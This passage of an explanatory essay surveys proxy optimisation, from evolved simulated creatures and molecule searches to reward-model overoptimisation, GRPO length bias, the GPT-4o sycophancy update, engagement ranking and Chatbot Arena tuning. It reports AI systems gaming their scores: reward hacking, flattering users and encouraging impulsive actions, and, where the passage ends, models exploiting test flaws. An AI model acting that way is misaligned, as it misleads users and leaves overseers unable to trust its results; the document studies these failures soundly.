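| A better system of lenses | A design with one lens over 20 metres thick | Yes, thickness | No |
| Creatures that swim | Bodies with small parts that twitched rapidly | Not in body shape | Yes, errors in calculating fast motion |
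| Soft robots that travel | Bodies of only a few cells that vibrated across the ground | Yes, number of cells | Yes, missed collisions with the ground |
| Brakes that stop a landing aircraft gently | Brakes that applied an enormous force | Yes, force | Yes, the force was recorded as zero |

The walking creatures came from work that the computer artist Karl Sims published in 1994. Both their bodies and the networks that controlled them could change. Each creature was scored on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall creatures could gain speed by falling, because their weight started high up and the fall turned that stored energy into motion. Some even somersaulted to travel further. Sims removed the advantage of height by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

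Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures, but his repair to the score failed. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The new winners were again extremely tall, and they kicked their lower ends off the ground and fell head first. This swung the lowest block high into the air, and they scored almost ten times as well as before. Krcah's new score still rewarded height, whereas Sims's repair worked because it dealt with the stored energy itself. Krcah's result fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the next-best design after a patch will often resemble the old one.

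The soft robots evolved to have very few cells only because the simulator handled small bodies badly. To save computing time, it simulated them in larger time steps. A robot with just a few cells could sink into the ground between steps, and the program then pushed it out with a strong upward force. Repeated pushes moved the robot along. The researchers raised the minimum number of cells, but they also changed how the program calculated the time step and handled contact with the ground. If they had only raised the minimum, the best robot might have had exactly the new minimum number of cells.

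In the aircraft example, the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator reported a perfectly gentle landing. An independent calculation of the force would have exposed this error immediately. Another search produced a lens 20 metres thick because the researchers had not thought to limit the thickness. In that case the simulator was correct, and the lens met every requirement they had written down and performed twice as well as earlier solutions.

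One extreme design in the collection proved good. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways to walk, so that it could adapt if a leg broke. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and had a program look for the fastest gait for every combination of fractions. They assumed that no gait could exist with all six at zero, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait is at the lower limit of every parameter, and it met the request without exploiting a bug. A rule against extreme values would have excluded it. However, this evidence comes from simulation, and the program found the gait because it was set to search every combination, including the extremes, whereas Sims's creatures reached an extreme that nobody had asked for.

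None of these cases shows how common the problem is. Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes from 90 submissions after asking specifically for surprises.

### Climbing a learned score

Simulating or building every candidate is often too expensive. Engineers may then train a *surrogate model* on designs with known performance and use its predictions as the score. A common way to search is *gradient ascent*. The program calculates which small change to the parameters would raise the prediction fastest, makes a change in that direction, and repeats:

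new design = old design + step size × slope of the predicted score.

Like other proxies learned from ordinary cases, the model tends to be least reliable for designs unlike those in its data. If it overestimates how good designs are in one direction and underestimates it in another, a search that follows the model's slope will tend to move in the first direction, and each step can take it further from the data that would have corrected the error.

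Keeping a search close to its data is an unsatisfactory solution because the best designs may lie outside the data. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Design-Bench* that a search can legitimately find designs better than any in its data. If performance is the sum of contributions from separate parts, the data may contain the best version of each part but no design that combines them all. A good model can predict that the combination will work.

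*Design-Bench* is a set of tasks for comparing search methods that have a fixed dataset and can't test new designs during the search. In one task, the search chooses 60 parameters for a four-legged robot called Ant, including the size, position and orientation of its limbs, to make it run as fast as possible. Each method uses data on 25,009 designs to propose 128 designs, and its result is the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. The table compares plain gradient ascent with conservative objective models (COMs), a method designed to prevent overestimates.

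| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | COMs | Source of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | Physics simulation |
| Superconductors | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | A second learned model |
| DNA sequences of eight letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 | Measured binding strengths |

On the robot task, plain ascent started from the best designs in the data and made them worse. On the DNA task, it did very well. One likely reason is that the training data covered about half of all possible eight-letter sequences, so the search could never get far from a known example. Plain ascent also beat COMs on the superconductor task, but that result is harder to interpret because the "true" scores were a model's predictions, and two models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

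COMs lower the model's predictions in the places where a search is likely to go. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model as follows:

1. Take designs from the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the model as it currently stands.
2. Adjust the model to lower its predictions for the designs this produces.
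3. At the same time, raise its predictions for the original designs and keep them close to the known scores.
4. Repeat until training ends, then run 50 steps of ascent from the best design in the data.

The quantity that training minimises is

½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction after climbing − average prediction on the data),

where α controls how cautious the model is. If α is too small, the overestimates remain. If it is too large, every new design looks bad and the search never leaves the data. Trabucco and Kumar's team proved that, with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs that the climb reaches is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly and uses an idealised description of how neural networks learn. Since the guarantee concerns an average, the model may still overrate an individual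 design.

The researchers also measured how searching for longer affected the true score. With an ordinary model, the score rose for a number of steps and soon declined if the search continued, whereas with COMs it remained high. They kept the model fixed and changed only the number of steps, so the decline is direct evidence that more optimisation can make designs worse.

The headline scores make both methods look more reliable than they are, because each is the score of the best of 128 proposed designs. On the Ant task, the median design scored 0.134 with plain ascent and 0.519 with COMs, both below the 0.565 of the best design already in the data. An engineer who could build only one robot might therefore do better to keep the existing design. These results show that plain ascent led to designs for which the model's predictions were wrong, but they don't show whether any limb had reached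 its maximum or minimum size, because they give only one score per robot.

### Recent searches for molecules, proteins and crystals

More recent systems take a generative model, which produces new designs resembling those in its training data, and train it further to raise a score. In *PairIT* (2026), the model starts from a known molecule and looks for changes that improve a property predicted by a second model. When the score did not reward similarity to the starting molecule, the search settled on molecules that the second model wrongly rated highly and that had almost nothing in common with the starting one, so similarity was close to its lower limit. VIN, one of the paper's measures of success, fell to 0% on a task about crossing from the blood into the brain and to 22% on a task about activity against HIV. Adding a penalty for low similarity restored the resemblance while keeping the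 predicted activity high. Rejecting the least similar molecules worked about as well.

Optimising a confidence score can push protein length to either end of its range. In *RosettaSearch* (2026), a language model proposed sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a structure-prediction program gave them a confidence score called pLDDT. Some sequences were trivially short and others excessively long. The language model also repeated short patterns that reliably scored well and added long runs of the amino acid alanine. The lengths were extreme or nearly extreme, but the repeated patterns were a loophole that would work at any length. The researchers gave the language model written feedback telling it to avoid these tricks.

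A high predicted score is weak evidence that such a protein would work. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) gives this warning about its own protein results, because the benchmark has no measure of biological viability separate from the learned score.

In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of crystal structures to produce materials that were new, different from one another, and either stable or close to stable. The benchmark measures stability by comparing a structure's energy with the lowest energy that known materials made of the same elements can achieve. Before this training, 13.4% of 2,500 generated structures met the criteria. An early version of the training raised the figure to 37.6%, but 53.5% of the successes contained just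 one element.

These structures were new ways of packing the atoms of familiar elements such as magnesium. The benchmark counted them as new because no known structure had the same packing, and as nearly stable because a single element has few known structures to compete with. Chemists would not regard them as useful discoveries. They were extreme solutions, with the number of elements at its lower limit of one, and they scored well because of a loophole in the benchmark. Without the single-element structures, the success rate was about 17.5%, compared with 13.2% before training. The search had therefore produced some real improvement, but much less than the score suggested.

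Prakash and colleagues then penalised single-element structures and ignored stability claims based on fewer than 12 comparison materials. They also penalised structures that appeared implausibly stable, since an earlier search had led to compositions where the energy model was wrong. With these changes the success rate reached 45.5%, and only four of the 1,138 successful structures contained a single element. They checked 67 structures with density functional theory, a slower method based on quantum mechanics, which agreed with the energy model on 63.

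This is good evidence that the guarded search was not mainly exploiting errors in the energy model, though a calculation can't show that anyone could make the materials. The result also depends on counting structures that are only close to stable. There were 8 fully stable new structures before training and 7 afterwards. Choosing the best of many samples from the original generator met the looser criteria only 7.7% of the time, because most of the structures it chose were already known, but it produced 72 fully stable new ones. A small change in the definition of success therefore reverses the ranking of the two methods.

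Another approach is to keep checking the surrogate model as the search moves away from its data. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models that predict molecular properties often fail on unfamiliar molecules. They repeatedly ran new quantum-chemistry simulations and retrained the predictor on the results. Their search found molecules with properties up to 0.44 standard deviations beyond the range in the original data, which the methods without retraining did not achieve. The share of stable molecules was also 3.5 times that of the next-best method. The molecules were extreme in their properties, but not necessarily in parameters such as size, and the evidence for them comes from simulation. The results suggest that a search can safely go beyond its data if new measurements correct the score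 along the way.

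## Experiments on language models trained or selected against a score

An engineer can list the parameters of a wing more completely than anyone can list those of a chatbot's answer, though a few of the answer's parameters, such as length, are easy to count. Searching for a better answer usually means increasing a learned score, as in the searches for robots and molecules.

### Reward models and two ways to search

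A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers.

To score answers, developers usually start by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train a second language model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number r that is higher for the answers people prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

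1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The reward model is therefore a surrogate for human judgement.

The simplest way to search is *best-of-n* sampling. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* instead changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, a program scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats many times. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small.

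Best-of-n can only return answers that the original model could have written. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit this way depends on how often the original model produces one and how many answers are sampled. If one answer in 10,000 fools the reward model, a batch of 100 contains such an answer about 1% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each success makes the exploit more likely in the next round.

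Researchers usually measure how strongly either method has optimised by the KL divergence between the new answers and those of the original model. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n (using the natural logarithm), and researchers normally treat this bound as the actual value. The formula gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### A true score that rises and then falls

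Measuring the true goal with human ratings is expensive, because detecting small differences takes a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each one.

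For each method, they fitted a formula to the gold score, which peaked and then fell as the smaller model's score kept rising:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score, with the original model's score set to 0, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. A larger α means a bigger gain from optimisation, and a larger β means losses set in sooner.

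As an example with invented values, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The slope of the best-of-n curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. At that point the KL divergence is 4, or about 147 answers, and the score is α²/(4β) = 1.

| Number of answers | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The decline is slow because d grows slowly with the number of answers. If β were half as large, the peak would be at d = 4, and anyone who stopped at a few thousand answers would conclude that more selection always helps. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

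Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

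Independent, normally distributed noise would only have slowed the rise, so it doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible, because the search moves towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments in the same setting, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better, but they did not track length along these curves. The curves are good evidence that harder search can make results worse, but they don't show that any parameter came near a limit.

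KL divergence doesn't measure how close a model's answers are to a limit. Suppose a model writes half its answers at the maximum permitted length, and training makes it write all of them at that length. The KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.7. Now suppose each answer has 20 places where the model is equally likely to use either of two equally long synonyms, and training makes it always choose the first. The KL divergence is 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, although the answers' lengths haven't changed. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence even to compare their two methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence for the same rise and fall in the score that stood in for human judgement.

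The gold model can also misjudge answers. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and it scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. One riddle is little evidence about the averages, but it is an example of a mistake that an experiment of this design cannot detect.

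### Newer models and answers that can be checked

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of comparison data, a relationship for which the earlier study had given no formula. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers, and recorded each proxy's highest gold score.

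These peaks closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using log M instead of its square root accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two is better. With either formula, the returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

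Their theory explains why data and search limit each other. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence the search may use and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. When K is the smaller term, more search can help. When the other term is smaller, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to guide the search, and going further risks overoptimisation. Because K is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n, a developer who collects more comparisons can afford to draw more answers. The theory suggests that n should grow at least as fast as the square root of M, but no faster than M itself.

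Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the 8,192 answers to imitate reinforcement learning and found the same pattern, but they did not train a model with reinforcement learning. Their formula describes the height of the peak but not how far the score falls after it.

If a question has a known answer, researchers can check a model's answer directly, without a second reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each question, used a reward model to choose one, and checked whether it was correct.

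| Questions | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

This is stronger evidence than a falling gold score, since a correct answer is what the user wants from an arithmetic question. The reward model outperformed two newer models of comparable size on the arithmetic questions, so it wasn't unusually bad. But both the language model and the reward model were small by 2026 standards, and the size of the decline varied greatly between the three sets of questions.

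*Whether or Where?* (2026) also reports that the proxy rose while verified correctness fell, and links this to heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. The effect also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into actions, with one score for safety and another for the task. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic.

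*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible paths for the true reward as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under the paper's assumptions, the reward changes direction at most once, which makes the best n easier to find if someone can measure the true reward at a few settings.

Results for best-of-n may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Some reward models now write out their reasoning and a verdict instead of giving a single number, and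 *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies how the capacity of these reward models affects the models trained against them.

### Answer length

Researchers have tracked the length of answers more closely than any other property. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences, and compared the models' answers before and after. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD conversations with machine-generated preferences.

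| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the reward barely rose among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same bands. A more restrained run, with more overlap, gave 15%.

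The Stack model gained least from length, probably because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so training had to raise the reward in other ways.

The raters' mild preference for longer answers became a strong one in the reward models' scores. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that the pairs they learned with high confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer had won.

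They then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone, using the score 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a chosen target length L. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the full reward model. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. The judges may have favoured long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained for length won 56% with 118 tokens. Training for length had evidently changed something else about the answers.

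Greater length was therefore not clearly harmful, and a longer answer can contain more information. The Stack results give better evidence of harm. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, PPO produced answers that averaged 148 tokens, shorter than those of the original model. The judges preferred them to the 257-token answers 57% of the time. The 257-token answers were a nearly extreme design that beat its starting point but lost to a moderate one that the biased score would have rated lower. Balancing did not work on RLCD, where the reward still had a correlation of 0.62 with length and the judges liked the new answers less than the old.

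### A training rule that lengthens wrong answers

A parameter can also drift when the score does not depend on it. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Its answers grew steadily longer during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this growth came partly from the training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), although many people had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

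For each question, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward R. In their experiments R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. The program calculates each answer's *advantage*, A = (R − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
3. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Each token receives a weight of A divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

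Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, short ones receive more encouragement per token. Over many rounds, the model should learn to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

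Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They call the result Dr. GRPO. Answers became longer as the reward improved with both versions, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the improvement had slowed. Wrong answers on the test questions were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

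The length rose because of the way the algorithm divided up the credit, so a better score would not have fixed it. This isn't overoptimisation of a proxy, because the reward contains no term for length and a longer wrong answer still earns 0. Someone who saw only the rising length might have wrongly blamed the metric.

The same mistake may have affected earlier work. Liu and colleagues found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, the software that Singhal and colleagues had used in 2023, so the code could have caused some of the lengthening they observed. The code can't explain the Stack result, because there a change in the preference data alone made the answers shorter.

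Later papers broadly support the mechanism but disagree about its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard questions increase the pressure towards longer outputs because they produce more wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias "not very significant" in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers usually influence training about equally. In GSPO, a related algorithm, correct answers dominate, and the same division by length makes answers progressively shorter.

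*R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths for a sample of 100 arithmetic questions. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens both before training and after the first 100 steps of GRPO, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, or 5%. The sample is small, so the increase could be partly chance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong. In the arithmetic sample, however, wrong answers were already much longer before training, probably because harder questions take more work. The gap between wrong and correct answers is therefore weak evidence of the bias unless it widens during training.

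Measurements of formatting are scarcer. Yu and colleagues note that reward models favour some kinds of formatting whether or not the answer is correct. In a test with a deliberately distorted reward, *R²PO* found format errors in 0.875% of answers after training with GRPO and in none after its own method. The faulty score had a real but small effect, and format errors are not the same as formatting pushed to an extreme. Agreement with the user is harder to count than tokens, and the best-known case of excessive agreement, OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, comes from a deployed product rather than an experiment.

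## Observations of deployed AI systems

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached people who were asking ChatGPT for advice about their own lives, so the stakes were higher than in a laboratory experiment. But deployed systems rarely have a control group of users who received the same product with one thing changed. Often the only detailed account comes from the developer, which decides what to publish.

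The deployed cases also mix two kinds of failure. In some, the system takes a useful quality too far. For example, a chatbot should sometimes agree with users, but one that always agrees is useless as an adviser. In others, the system exploits a loophole, such as passing a test without doing the task. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether less of the same behaviour would have been welcome.

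### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, under control.

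OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training. In April, OpenAI may therefore have changed how this feedback entered the reward, rather than using it for the first time.

The updated ChatGPT model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

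Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let x be the model's agreeableness, from 0 to 10. The primary signal, −(x − 4)², is highest at x = 4 and has weight w in the total score. A new signal adds 2x, which moves the best-scoring x to 4 + 1/w, or to 10 if that is lower. Adding the new signal while w is 1 moves the best value from 4 to 5. Cutting w to 0.2 without adding the new signal leaves it at 4. Doing both moves it to 9, which is nearly extreme.

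OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with usage patterns and side-by-side preferences. A model trained to earn thumbs-up votes should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good, so the A/B test wasn't an independent check that could expose an inflated score.

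Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the model anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

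This case is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading proxy, since the company with the most data on the update withdrew it within days and blamed its own reward signals. It is weaker evidence that optimising a proxy leads to extremes. OpenAI published no measurement of how often the model agreed with people before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can say whether agreement came near a limit. The update also changed the score, so the case doesn't show what happens when a developer optimises a fixed score harder, which the laboratory experiments on overoptimisation did show. The rollback reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which one caused the problem.

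### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In April 2023 Twitter's system used predictions of ten kinds of *engagement*, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Engagement is a proxy for what people want to see, and outsiders can check how good a proxy it is by asking users what they want to see.

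In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. Each participant's chronological list served as a control, which makes this much stronger evidence than a developer's account of its own product.

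The table gives the main differences between the two lists, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological list's ratings. A positive number means the engagement-ranked tweets scored higher.

| Rating | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
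| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was a slightly useful proxy for people's stated preferences overall but a harmful one for political tweets. Someone who checked only the overall average would have concluded that the ranking worked.

Whether the ranking failed depends on whose goal it is judged against, as with EURISKO's fleets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological list, so the ranking worked well if the company wanted attention. One could also argue that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers, which may reflect what they wish they preferred to read.

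Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This list had less anger and partisanship than the engagement-ranked one. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that switched to this score might replace one bias with another. The test was limited because the researchers could choose only from the tweets each person had rated, about half of which Twitter's ranking had picked.

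The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study covered only one point in time. It could understate the long-term effect if engagement ranking also leads people to write angrier posts, since those would appear in the chronological list too. However, Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on how polarised users' feelings were.

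None of these differences is close to extreme. A shift of half a standard deviation in average anger is noticeable, but it leaves most tweets well inside the range that people already wrote. The ranking did pick extreme values of predicted engagement, because it puts the highest-scoring tweets first, but anger rose only as far as it helped to predict engagement.

### Tuning models to a public leaderboard

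Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, ranks language models by public votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using essentially the same formula as reward models. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Developers pay close attention to this ranking, so it has become a target as well as a measure.

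In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model in the Arena and then released only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

Picking the version with the highest score selects partly for luck. To gauge this effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If these are ordinary 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Two versions of a larger model, trained slightly differently, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice what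 noise alone would typically produce, so voters may really have preferred the higher-scoring version.

The paper's simulations suggest larger effects, but the reported sizes are hard to reconcile. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. If scores are normally distributed, the first gain would require a standard deviation between versions of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

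LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected to this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the simulated gain was therefore not evidence about the real leaderboard. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had been collected.

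The objection to the simulation is fair, since new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but they can't remove the part that comes from picking whichever version best suits voters' tastes. The operators regard this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. They are right if the goal is to satisfy voters' tastes, but a company releasing a model for medical or legal work may want something else. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first replies didn't address this point. In his view, letting companies try dozens of versions and publish only the winner encourages them to game the ranking.

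Singh and colleagues also tested how training on Arena data affects a model. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different mixture of data. They compared each version's answers to ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions, with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. Another language model judged the answers. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

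| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving general knowledge or harming it much. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because it has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that figure comes from ordinary models and might not hold for one trained on Arena data.

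Some of the gain may come from repeated questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions asked in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer that saw one month's questions could prepare for some of the next month's.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its product. Neither side measured whether tuning pushed any feature of the answers, such as length or friendliness, towards a limit.

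### Passing tests without doing the task

By 2026, models that write and run software had become so good at exploiting flaws in tests that some measurements were useless. The evidence for this comes from evaluators' tests, not records of everyday use, but developers had released the tested models or were about to.

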